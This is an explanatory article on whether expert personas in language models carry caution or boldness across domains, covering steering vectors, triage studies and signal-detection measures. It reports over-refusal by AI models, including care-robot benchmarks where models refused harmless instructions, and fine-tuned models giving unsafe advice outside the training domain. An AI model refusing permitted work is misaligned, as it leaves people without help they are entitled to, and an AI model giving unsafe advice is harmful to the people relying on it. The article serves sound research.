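# How expert personas in language models carry caution or aggression from one domain to another

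## What is a persona in a language model, and what does it mean for one to carry over?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of human writing to produce text one fragment at a time. The same model often serves people whose questions call for different attitudes to risk. A patient might ask whether a tight chest can wait until Monday, while a trader might ask whether to hold a falling share over the weekend. The patient needs an adviser who sends people to hospital on fairly weak evidence, but the trader needs one who will accept a real chance of loss, because trading always involves some risk. The attitude suited to one job may carry over to the other, making the model too bold with patients or too timid with money.

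Such mixed use is already common. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, at about one in ten conversations. Developers also sell one family of models to several professions. For example, Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) describes versions of Anthropic's model Claude for healthcare and financial services.

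Wang, Zhang and Chu (2026), in *FOCUS*, call it cross-domain coupling when a persona's behaviour carries over into a domain for which nobody activated or trained it. They measured models' accuracy but not their caution, so the idea that caution carries over is still a conjecture. Testing it requires exact definitions of "persona", "caution" and "carry over".

### What counts as a persona, and how to bring one out

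*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that fits a short description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (given to flattery). "Emergency physician" and "cautious adviser" fit the definition too. The definition doesn't require the model to have a character or any view of who it is. The only measure of a persona is the fraction of answers in a batch that a second language model judges to match the description.

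A language model can take on many personas because of how it is trained, according to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The model first learns to predict text by all sorts of writers, which lets it continue in the voice of many different characters. Later training makes one character, a helpful Assistant, the default. The model can still play the others, and Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost.

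Persona activation means getting a model to adopt a persona. The easiest way is with a system prompt, an instruction that a service's operator places before the conversation. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used a single sentence made up of "You are a" and a role, such as emergency department physician, and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. They also tested a bold physician and a cautious one.

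Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so it can affect every later conversation, whereas a system prompt has no effect once the operator deletes it. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned models on medical questions paired with unsafe answers, then asked the same models about do-it-yourself repairs. The models gave unsafe advice both in medicine, which is in-domain because the training examples covered it, and in home repair, which is out-of-domain.

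Activation steering works on the model's internal activity while it is writing, and leaves both the prompt and the weights alone.

### Persona vectors and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, for every fragment of the text. These lists are the model's internal activity, or activations. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, a small open model used in several of these experiments, has 28 layers.

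To find a persona vector, researchers collect answers in which the model shows the persona and answers in which it does not. They average the activity at one layer over each batch and subtract the second average from the first. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) produces its two batches with opposed instructions, for example "Respond like a strategic planner." and "Do not plan or outline.", and writes the result as

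$$v_l = \overline{a_l}(Y^+) - \overline{a_l}(Y^-)$$

where $l$ is the layer, $Y^+$ the answers with the persona and $Y^-$ the answers without it. Steering then adds a multiple of the vector to the activity at that layer for each fragment the model writes: $\tilde{a}_l = a_l + \alpha v_l$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose the lists had only three numbers. If the activity averages (2, 5, 1) over cautious answers and (2, 1, 3) over the others, the persona vector is the difference, (0, 4, −2), and steering at half strength adds (0, 2, −1) to the activity.

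Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism. They wrote five prompts that encourage generosity and five that discourage it, and applied them to 50 moral dilemmas. They dropped the pairs of responses that a judge model rated as lacking a clear contrast. The vector was the average difference in activations between the remaining pairs at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5. They then had the model play the Dictator Game, in which a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger. The model gave $15 on average without steering, and as much as $55 when they added three times the vector.

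Two of their other results suggest problems with doing the same for caution. First, subtracting the vector did not reliably make the model selfish, and below a strength of −2 it offered more money again in two of the games. Subtracting a caution vector may therefore not make a model bold. Second, the model's tone did not always match its conduct. When it was steered towards forgiveness, the judge model rated its answers as more forgiving, but in a game about trusting a partner who had cheated before, the steered model made the less forgiving choice. A medical model could likewise give many warnings and still send the patient home.

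### Caution as a decision threshold

It's better to define caution by what a model does. A model's decision threshold is the estimated probability of harm above which it escalates, warns or refuses. This threshold is low in a cautious model and high in an aggressive one.

Where should it sit? Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, derive the answer from expected costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient needs emergency care. Sending the patient to hospital is a mistake with probability $1-p$, and that false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$. Keeping the patient at home is a mistake with probability $p$, and that miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. Escalating is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ is smaller than $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, which rearranges to

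$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. That second ratio is realistic for cancer. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert, and the 5% threshold weights a missed malignancy about 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary escalation. Medical statisticians have long used the rule in reverse to infer people's values from their thresholds. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

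A model with a misplaced threshold makes more errors in one direction than the other. Over-triage means sending a patient to more urgent care than needed, and under-triage means sending one to less urgent care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ran 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations, through OpenAI's consumer health tool. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, including some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, whom it told to get checked within a day or two. For each persona, Abdullahi and colleagues measure how often it assigns the most urgent label regardless of the true severity, and the ratio of over-triage to under-triage among its errors. They note that neither kind of error is always worse, since the right balance depends on the setting.

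Outside triage, the most common sign of excess caution is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *CLINIC* (2025) tests for it with questions like "define lethal dose of morphine", which a nurse might have good reason to ask. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that harmful text in the documents a model retrieves can make it refuse a benign question. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that 72 models refused harmless instructions to a care robot 11.9% of the time on average, and that Claude Opus 4.6 refused them 33.5% of the time.

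### A moved threshold and a change in skill

A model may over-refuse because its threshold for refusing is low, or because a word like "lethal" makes it overestimate the probability of harm. Results from the care-robot benchmark hint that models differ in both their thresholds and how well they judge harm. If only thresholds differed, the models that obeyed the fewest harmful instructions would also refuse the most harmless ones, but the correlation between the two across the 72 models was close to zero (−0.10).

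Signal-detection theory, a method from psychology, separates skill from the threshold for acting. It uses the hit rate $H$ (how often a model acts when it should) and the false-alarm rate $F$ (how often it acts when it shouldn't). Skill is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, and the threshold, called the criterion, is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. Greater skill widens the gap between hits and false alarms, while changing the criterion raises or lowers both.

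Accuracy can hide the difference between a model's skill and its criterion for acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two models on a test of when to call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64, but Gemma hardly ever called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers also steered four models towards acting and trained each to imitate its own steered copy, which shifted the criterion without a significant change in skill.

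Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, came closer to testing whether attitudes leak from one domain to another. Zhou took a model that reads photographs, extracted a "fear" direction from emotional scenes containing no building damage, and added it while the model inspected buildings after earthquakes. The model then flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings (75.7%), up from 10 (27.0%). Neither a random direction of the same size nor a happiness direction had a significant effect. The model's ability to tell unsafe buildings from the others did not improve; $d'$ fell from 1.52 to about 1.03, and Zhou's figures imply that false alarms rose from none to about ten of the 28 other buildings. These estimates are rough because the test had only 65 buildings. Still, a direction extracted from emotional scenes changed the model's threshold for flagging a building as unsafe. Zhou added the direction during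 the building task, so the experiment can't show whether this happens without intervention, and it tested fear rather than an expert persona.

The word "conservative" is easy to misread in this literature because it describes a model that is slow to answer "yes". In Zhou's test "yes" means "unsafe", so a conservative model leaves people in damaged buildings. A cautious model has a low threshold for harm, so it is quicker to call a building unsafe.

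Much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage probably came from its threshold for referring patients. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and asked for the triage decision in a separate query. Given one emergency and one non-emergency at random, every model assigned the emergency a higher probability at least 95% of the time. That includes GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model underneath the health tool, yet the tool caught only 48% of emergencies while wrongly referring about 10% of the other patients. When the prompt stated that a miss was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The threshold doesn't explain all of the under-triage, because the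 tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The product's exact configuration is also secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can determine how much the threshold contributed.

### The coupling claim in numbers, and what would prove it

Wang and colleagues claim that coupling works in two directions, making a model too aggressive in healthcare and too conservative in financial trading. The cost rule can illustrate both, for example in a case where the model estimates a 20% chance of harm.

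In the clinic, let a miss cost 19 and a false alarm 1. The threshold is 5%, so the patient should go to hospital. A model that has brought a 50% threshold over from trading keeps the patient at home, at an expected cost of 3.8 against 0.8 for the referral. Now let the 20% be the chance that a trade loses money, on a desk where passing up a good trade costs as much as taking a bad one. The threshold is 50% and the trade should go ahead. A model with the clinic's 5% threshold turns it down, along with nearly every other trade it sees. (Real trades come in sizes, so timidity might also appear as small positions, which a yes-or-no threshold doesn't capture.)

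An experiment that showed this happening would need three things at once:

1. A persona activated for one domain, by prompt, fine-tuning or steering, with the same model minus the persona as a baseline. Default thresholds differ a lot without any expert persona. Dong and colleagues found two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on opposite sides of the neutral point, so a timid answer about shares may be nothing more than a model's ordinary habit.
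2. Behaviour measured in another domain. If a medical persona changes medical answers, that only confirms that the activation worked.
3. A measure of caution as well as accuracy. A medical persona could make a model worse at picking shares through plain loss of skill, or leave its accuracy untouched while its threshold moves a long way. Counting the two kinds of error separately is the minimum. Asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations is better, because Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found that small models change their stated probabilities when only the costs change, and then often act against the probabilities they have just stated.

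## Does telling a model to be a doctor make it more careful?

Abdullahi and colleagues, in *The Persona Paradox*, provide two of those three things. They compared medical language models with and without a persona, and they counted over-triage and under-triage separately. They lack a second domain because they tested the models only in medicine. But they used the same persona for both emergency and routine patients, which tests whether an attitude suited to one group causes trouble with the other.

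### One sentence in front of five models

The one-sentence system prompt gave the model the role of an emergency department physician, a bold or cautious version of that physician, an emergency department nurse, or a helpful assistant. The researchers also ran every model with no persona. Four of the five models, with 7, 8, 70 and 72 billion parameters, belong to the HuatuoGPT-o1 family, which was built for medical reasoning. These four write out their reasoning before they answer, but the fifth, MedGemma-27B, does not.

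In the triage task, a model read a patient's details and replied with one letter: A for staying home, B for routine care or C for emergency care. In 1,466 cases, the patient had come to an urban emergency department with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain). Another 201 cases described routine complaints.

The models also answered 466 questions from PatientSafetyBench, a public collection of prompts that invite unsafe replies, such as overconfident diagnoses. The researchers added pressure to each question by saying that the user has no access to proper medical care and that a friend has said the idea is fine.

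### Better with strokes, worse with routine complaints

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model's letter matched the reference label. The emergency physician and nurse personas raised accuracy on the stroke cases by up to about 20 percentage points compared with no persona. On the routine cases, they often lowered it, by about 10 points.

The gain of 20 is probably a best case. There were seven times as many stroke cases as routine ones, so if every case counted equally, a gain of 20 on the stroke cases and a loss of 10 on the routine ones would give an overall gain of about 16, but Abdullahi and colleagues describe the overall gain as modest.

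Two other measures reflect caution more directly. Medical roles raised risk propensity, the share of all cases labelled as emergencies, by up to 0.21 (21 more per 100 patients), with the largest increase in the 7-billion-parameter model. They also raised risk sensitivity, the ratio of over-triage to under-triage errors, by up to 0.76, with the largest increase in the 70-billion-parameter model, so a larger share of that model's errors involved sending people in unnecessarily.

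An emergency title made these models more careful, if careful means quick to escalate. It is harder to establish whether the title also made them better at telling a sick patient from a well one.

### How a moved threshold could produce the same pattern

In an invented example, a model assesses 100 emergency cases, of which 90 are urgent, and 100 routine cases, of which 20 are. Without a persona, it sends in 70% of the urgent patients and wrongly sends in 20% of the others. With the persona, those rates rise to 90% and 47% because the model's threshold for sending patients in drops, moving the criterion from 0.16 to −0.60. The model's ability to tell urgent cases from non-urgent ones stays the same, with $d'$ at about 1.36 both times.

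| | Emergency set, no persona | Emergency set, persona | Routine set, no persona | Routine set, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients sent in | 63 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Other patients sent in | 2 of 10 | 4.7 of 10 | 16 of 80 | 37.6 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 71% | 86% | 78% | 60% |

The model has learned nothing about strokes and forgotten nothing about sore throats, yet its accuracy rises by 15 points in one set and falls by 18 in the other. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who are truly urgent, the change in accuracy is

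$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\Delta H - (1-\pi)\,\Delta F$$

where $\Delta H$ is the rise in the hit rate and $\Delta F$ the rise in the false-alarm rate. With rises of 20 and 27 points, the lower threshold improves accuracy wherever more than 57% of the patients are urgent and reduces it everywhere else.

This could explain all of the published pattern in accuracy. Suppose that every stroke case was urgent and one routine case in five was. If the hit rate rises from 70% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 8% to 26%, skill is again unchanged, but accuracy rises by 20 points on the stroke cases and falls by about 10 on the routine cases.

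Whether it explains the pattern depends on how many patients in each set were truly urgent, and Abdullahi and colleagues don't report that share for either set. However, when the 72-billion-parameter model was told to be an emergency physician, it labelled about 68% of all cases as emergencies and made only about one over-triage error for every hundred under-triage errors. Nearly all the cases it called urgent must therefore have been urgent, so urgent cases make up two thirds or more of the whole collection. Most of those must be stroke patients, since routine cases are only 12% of the total.

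The mix of cases in the routine set is less clear. The paper credits those 201 cases to Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, but that study describes only 40 emergency department patients, 37 of whom had enough data for triage.

Case mix is a problem in other triage studies too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89%, with the caveat that it should be interpreted in light of the cases. Half of its 50 invented patients needed emergency care at once, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. The same program would score at least two thirds on the stroke-heavy collection.

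A lower accuracy score in routine care doesn't necessarily mean worse care, either, because accuracy counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral as equal mistakes. In the routine set of the invented example, the persona prevents 4 missed emergencies but adds about 22 unnecessary referrals. If a missed emergency is more than 5.4 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, patients are better off with the less accurate model.

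### Do prompts usually move the threshold or the skill?

Evidence from outside the persona experiments makes a shifted threshold the more likely explanation for most of the effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt and measured how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. The average criterion, which is lower when models refuse more, was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. The difference went the same way in all 13 models. The models' ability to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, measured by $d'$, changed less, and less consistently. More explicit wording also made the models more willing to refuse, with no significant change in $d'$.

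These instructions were about safety rather than job titles, and three of the models were tested on only about 30 requests each. However, *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different set of judgements. Attempts to bias a model's answers mainly moved the criterion, with smaller but not negligible changes in skill.

One triage benchmark suggests the opposite. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patients who reveal their symptoms in stages, first with no instruction and then with a short one to be brief, safe and action-oriented. A HuatuoGPT-o1 model missed 86.3% of the urgent cases without the instruction and 56.9% with it. Its false urgent alarms also fell, from 1.8% to 0.5%, whereas a lower threshold for calling a case urgent would have raised them.

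MedGemma-27B behaved differently under the same instruction. It became much less likely to miss a patient who needed professional care (27.4% missed before, 8.9% after), but slightly more likely to miss one who needed urgent care (23.5% before, 27.5% after). Its thresholds for recommending any professional care and for recommending urgent care moved in opposite directions, so it doesn't make much sense to describe the model as simply more or less cautious.

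Some of the apparent gain in skill may come from the length limit. Hua and colleagues cut answers off at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, and flagged 14.3% of the uninstructed answers as possibly affected, compared with 4.0% of the instructed ones. An instruction to be brief helps a model state its advice before it reaches the limit. But a short prompt may well improve triage in ways that a threshold doesn't capture, and the stroke results could partly reflect such an improvement.

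### What calibration and consistency add

Abdullahi and colleagues report two further measures that might have distinguished skill from threshold. One is calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They computed the expected calibration error from the probabilities a model assigned to A, B and C. To do this, they grouped the cases by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With the emergency personas, this error fell by about 20 points on the stroke cases and grew on the routine ones.

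The improvement in calibration may only reflect the improvement in accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in every answer and right 65% of the time, its calibration error is 30 points. If its accuracy rises to 85% for any reason, including a lower threshold for urgency on a set full of urgent patients, the error drops to 10 points with no change in confidence. Likewise, if accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, calibration gets worse. Accuracy and calibration error moved by similar amounts, which fits this explanation, but confirming it would require the models' average confidence under each persona.

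The consistency results are more informative. For each case, the researchers compared the letter the model gave the highest probability with the letter it wrote. The consistency rate is the percentage of usable answers in which the two match. On stroke cases, it rose by about 4 points for the largest model and showed no clear pattern for the others. On routine cases, it fell by about 20 points in some of the smaller models.

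A drop of that size means that the persona didn't affect the probabilities and the written answers equally, because most of the pairs would still match if both had shifted together. Perhaps the persona influences the reasoning that these models write before they choose a letter. In any case, a smooth fall in a single threshold doesn't fully explain the smaller models' losses in routine care. We would need separate hit and false-alarm rates for the two kinds of letter to find out what else was going on.

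### "Cautious" and "bold"

Asking for a cautious physician did not reliably make the models more careful. The experiment kept the physician role fixed and added one adjective. In the 72-billion-parameter model, the cautious physician labelled 72% of cases as emergencies and the bold one 69%. In MedGemma the order was reversed, with 87% for the bold physician and 85% for the cautious one. Of the two other models for which Abdullahi and colleagues give an order, one labelled more cases as emergencies when cautious and the other when bold.

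The ratio of over-triage to under-triage was just as erratic. "Cautious" raised it from 0.01 to 0.14 in the 72-billion-parameter model, while "bold" raised it from 0.53 to 0.73 in MedGemma.

These adjectives also had little effect on how often the models escalated. In three of the models, both adjectives raised the share of emergencies above the plain physician's by at most 4 points, while the medical role itself raised it by up to 21 points. One possible reason is that "bold" is ambiguous. A bold emergency physician might be one who acts decisively, which in triage means sending the patient in.

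Describing how the persona behaves in more detail affects caution much more. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine surgery department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a compression of the spinal cord in the neck. They reused the same case reports and risk assessments in every run and changed only the prompts for the deputy and the head of department, who makes the final decision. With no persona, the head chose to operate at once in 57% of runs. An autocratic head did so in 93%, and an avoidant one in 2%.

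Part of this is obedience, since the autocratic prompt told the head to decide quickly and the avoidant prompt told it to prefer the non-operative option. But the researchers also wrote versions that described only temperament and didn't mention treatment or tests. With those prompts, the autocratic head operated at once in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant head in 15%. The effects of the autocratic and avoidant rule-based prompts kept the same direction when the researchers reworded the rules, and when they gave the head and the deputy a different model.

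The personas seem to have mostly changed the threshold for operating, while the ranking of the patients stayed largely the same. The autocratic head's decisions varied on only three cases, the same three on which the head without a persona never operated. Bai and colleagues had no correct answers to score against, so they can't say which head made better decisions.

It is also unclear which of these heads was the careful one. The avoidant head ordered 5.1 tests per run, compared with 2.8 without a persona, but it mostly postponed surgery, which it still intended to perform in 88% of runs. One case was a 75-year-old man whose gait was failing and who might have had fluid on the brain as well as a compressed spinal cord. Without a persona, the head reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic head chose to operate each time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real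 doctors also operated on his neck first, but he kept getting worse, and they later had to drain the fluid.

A strong persona can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Without a persona, all three runs produced the same decision in half of the cases. With the autocratic or avoidant persona, they did so in 85% to 90%. But a system that nearly always makes the same decision would produce three matching decisions in 81% to 86% of cases by chance.

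### What the clinicians thought

Doctors might notice differences that accuracy scores don't measure, so Abdullahi and colleagues also collected judgements of quality. First, a panel of three language models ranked the answers given under different personas. On the patient-safety questions, the panel generally preferred medical personas and tended to rate answers from "cautious" personas as safer than those from "bold" ones, even though the two adjectives had no consistent effect on triage. There were exceptions, such as questions about unlicensed medical practice, where the panel ranked the 70-billion-parameter model with no persona above the emergency physician persona for both safety and helpfulness.

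The panel's judgments are weak evidence because its members agreed little about which persona was best in a given case, and two of the three were HuatuoGPT-o1 models also used in the experiment.

Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers, one from a medical persona and one from a non-medical one, without knowing which was which. Two were attending physicians with more than ten years of practice, the third was a recent graduate, and all three co-authored the paper. They saw 50 pairs of answers to safety questions and 50 pairs of triage explanations, stated a preference, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Among safety judgements made with a confidence of at least 50, they preferred the medical persona 77.5% of the time. For triage explanations, the figure was 59.2%.

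The clinicians agreed moderately on safety, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.43 means they agree about 71% of the time. The average is based on only 16 safety responses, the ones the clinicians had judged with enough confidence.

The researchers computed no kappa for reasoning quality because they classed 95.9% of the responses as low in confidence. That percentage may count the cases in which at least one clinician was unsure. It can't count single judgements with a confidence below 50, because only about six of the 149 judgements would then remain, and no split of six yields a preference of 59.2%. Whatever it counts, the doctors did not feel able to say which persona reasoned better.

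The way the researchers picked the pairs casts doubt on their conclusion that the clinicians' choices support using language models to judge safety. They used only pairs on which all three judge models agreed, half of them won by a medical persona and half by a non-medical one. If the clinicians had agreed with the judges, they would have chosen the medical answer about 50% of the time. They chose it 77.5% of the time, which suggests that they disagreed with the judges in more than a quarter of the decisions they were confident about, unless those decisions were mostly about pairs that the medical persona had won.

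None of these preferences measures caution in the sense of a threshold.

### Emergency roles, prompts and medicine only

A job title may matter less in other models. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to recommend treatment for 100 patients with gastrointestinal cancer, assigning it the role of a surgical, medical or radiation oncologist. The model used the vocabulary of the assigned specialty in at least 94% of its answers. Its recommendations matched those of a real panel of specialists in 84%, 84% and 78% of cases, with no significant difference between the roles.

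With 100 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it did not test a prompt without a medical role. The three oncologists were also not unanimous in 28 of the cases. Even so, the study found nothing close to a 20-point swing. Bai and colleagues used models newer than GPT-5, and their behavior still changed a great deal with the persona, so a newer model is not necessarily immune to persona effects. What the persona describes may matter more than how recent the model is. "Surgical oncologist" names a field of knowledge, while "autocratic" describes a way of making decisions, and "emergency physician" arguably does some of both.

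Abdullahi and colleagues tested only emergency roles, so their study lacks the most useful comparison, a family-doctor persona. If that persona had done well on the routine cases, the problem would be the mismatch between an emergency role and an ordinary patient. Any medical title might make a model quicker to escalate if the family doctor had escalated just as readily. They also used only prompts, so their results may not hold for personas created by fine-tuning or steering.

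The emergency prompt was still in place when the models handled the routine cases, so they were playing the role they had been given. A hospital that used one system prompt for every service would create the same situation. The experiment didn't test whether a persona persists after the operator removes it, or appears in work for which nobody requested it. Since every case was medical, it also can't show whether an emergency physician's readiness to escalate would affect advice on other subjects.

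## What does an expert persona do to tasks outside its field?

An expert persona often makes a model worse at tasks outside the persona's field, but it can hurt performance just as much within that field. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave six open models 12 personas and tested them on a wide range of subjects, most of them unrelated to the persona in use. They measured answer quality and, separately, how often the models refused harmful requests.

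### The grid of personas and tasks

Eight of the personas were specialists: a writer, a role-player, a logical reasoner, a mathematician, a programmer, an expert in extracting data from documents, a scientist and a humanities scholar. The other four described ways of behaving: a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant one. Each persona came in three lengths, from a single sentence ("You are a mathematician.") to a paragraph of about 110 words.

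The eight specialists match the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. Hu and colleagues therefore drew a grid with a row for each persona and a column for each category. Each cell holds the model's score with that persona minus its score without one. The diagonal cells cover personas working in their own fields, such as the mathematician doing maths, and the other cells cover work outside those fields, such as the mathematician writing emails or the humanities scholar debugging code. If personas helped in their own field and hurt performance elsewhere, the diagonal would show gains and the other cells would show losses.

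The published grid is a heat map, but the paper's table of scores gives the matching expert's score in each category and the average over all 12 personas. The average of the other 11 follows by subtraction. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it comes out like this:

| Task | No persona | Matching expert | Average of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 7.20 | 7.30 | 7.34 |
| Role-play | 7.55 | 7.65 | 7.56 |
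| Reasoning | 7.30 | 7.70 | 7.20 |
| Maths | 8.50 | 8.35 | 8.37 |
| Coding | 7.40 | 6.75 | 7.55 |
| Extraction | 6.15 | 6.35 | 6.73 |
| Science | 7.95 | 8.55 | 8.04 |
| Humanities | 8.40 | 7.55 | 8.14 |
| Mean | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.62 |

Personas from the wrong field did no harm on average, and the matching expert beat them in only three of eight categories. Hu and colleagues read their heat map more favourably and say the matching expert generally beats a random persona in this model. Most of the differences are probably noise, since each category has ten questions and the margin of error on the programmer's coding score is a full point. Only the scientist's lead in science is clearly bigger than its margin of error.

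Mistral-7B did worse with almost any persona. Its mean score was 8.74 without a persona, 7.38 with one that didn't match the task and 7.16 with one that did. In one example, the model without a persona correctly worked out that the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice is 35/36. When told to be a mathematician, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3 instead of one.

Two other models were trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. In these, every persona improved reasoning, coding and science scores, by about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 points on average. Even a humanities persona improved coding, which it can't have done by supplying expertise in programming. Hu and colleagues point out that these models were trained mainly on reasoning, coding and science problems, and they think that any long, structured prompt brings that training out.

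### Losses in general knowledge

Multiple-choice tests give more reliable results because they contain far more questions. MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, has 14,042. Qwen 2.5 answered 71.6% of them correctly without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts, but they did not test this directly.

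The size of the loss varies enormously between models. In this table, the assigned expert is the persona that the researchers picked for each of MMLU's four subject groups:

| Model | No persona | Average of 12 personas | Assigned expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
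| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Matching the persona's field to the task sometimes recovers part of the accuracy lost by adding a persona. Llama answered 58.9% of the science questions correctly with no persona, 36.5% with the average persona and 45.1% with a scientist persona.

Some of Llama's loss comes from removing the model's default system prompt, which the persona replaced, rather than from the persona itself. Just leaving the system prompt empty lowered Llama's accuracy from 68.4% to 64.0%.

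Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions and found that none did significantly better than no role. Matching the role's field to the question raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that results varied more across 162 personas than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", which shows that personas do more than reword the prompt.

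A later paper, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), compared expert personas from the right field, a related field and an unrelated one, using nine models and 27 tasks. Each step closer to the right field added 0.2 points. Yet giving the model irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered its score by almost 30 points. That figure exaggerates the typical effect because the researchers took the worst of 12 names or six colours for each task, and the worst of several noisy results will usually look bad. But these details also did significant harm on average. A favourite colour implies no attitude to risk and no professional knowledge, so neither can explain this harm.

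These are mostly small or older models, but newer ones have a similar problem with instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests in which real users had assigned a role and ran them with and without the role on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added requirements that a program can check, such as writing exactly eight sentences. The role lowered the share of answers that met the requirements by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model, and longer answers did not account for the drop. With the role, most models also gave answers with more expert depth. Since the users had chosen roles to suit their tasks, a mismatch between fields can't explain the drop.

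### A score below guessing

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, Llama's lowest score with a persona was 21.8%, on four-choice social-science questions. It scored 77.3% on them without a persona, and random guessing would score about 25%.

The scoring program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counted the most probable letter as the model's choice. Because the program didn't score written answers, the persona can't have broken the answer format in the usual way, by making the model chat or refuse when it should have given a letter.

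Lost knowledge is not a convincing explanation either. None of the 12 personas was a social scientist, so the researchers used the helpful assistant for social science, as they did for a group of miscellaneous subjects. Llama scored 68.0% on the miscellaneous subjects, about 6 points below its normal result. For lost knowledge to be the cause, a request to be helpful would have had to erase the model's knowledge of economics but leave its knowledge of accounting nearly intact. With the same persona, the distilled Qwen model did worse on the miscellaneous subjects (28.1%) than in social science (40.5%), the opposite of Llama's pattern.

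More likely, the persona gave Llama a fixed bias towards one letter. The program compares the probabilities of the four letters even if the model is much more likely to begin its answer with a word like "The". All four probabilities may then be tiny, and a slight bias towards one letter could determine the answer to every question. A model that always picks the same letter is right only on the questions where that letter is correct, which could easily be 21.8% of them. Random guessing would rarely score that low, because on roughly 3,000 questions it should score within about two points of 25%.

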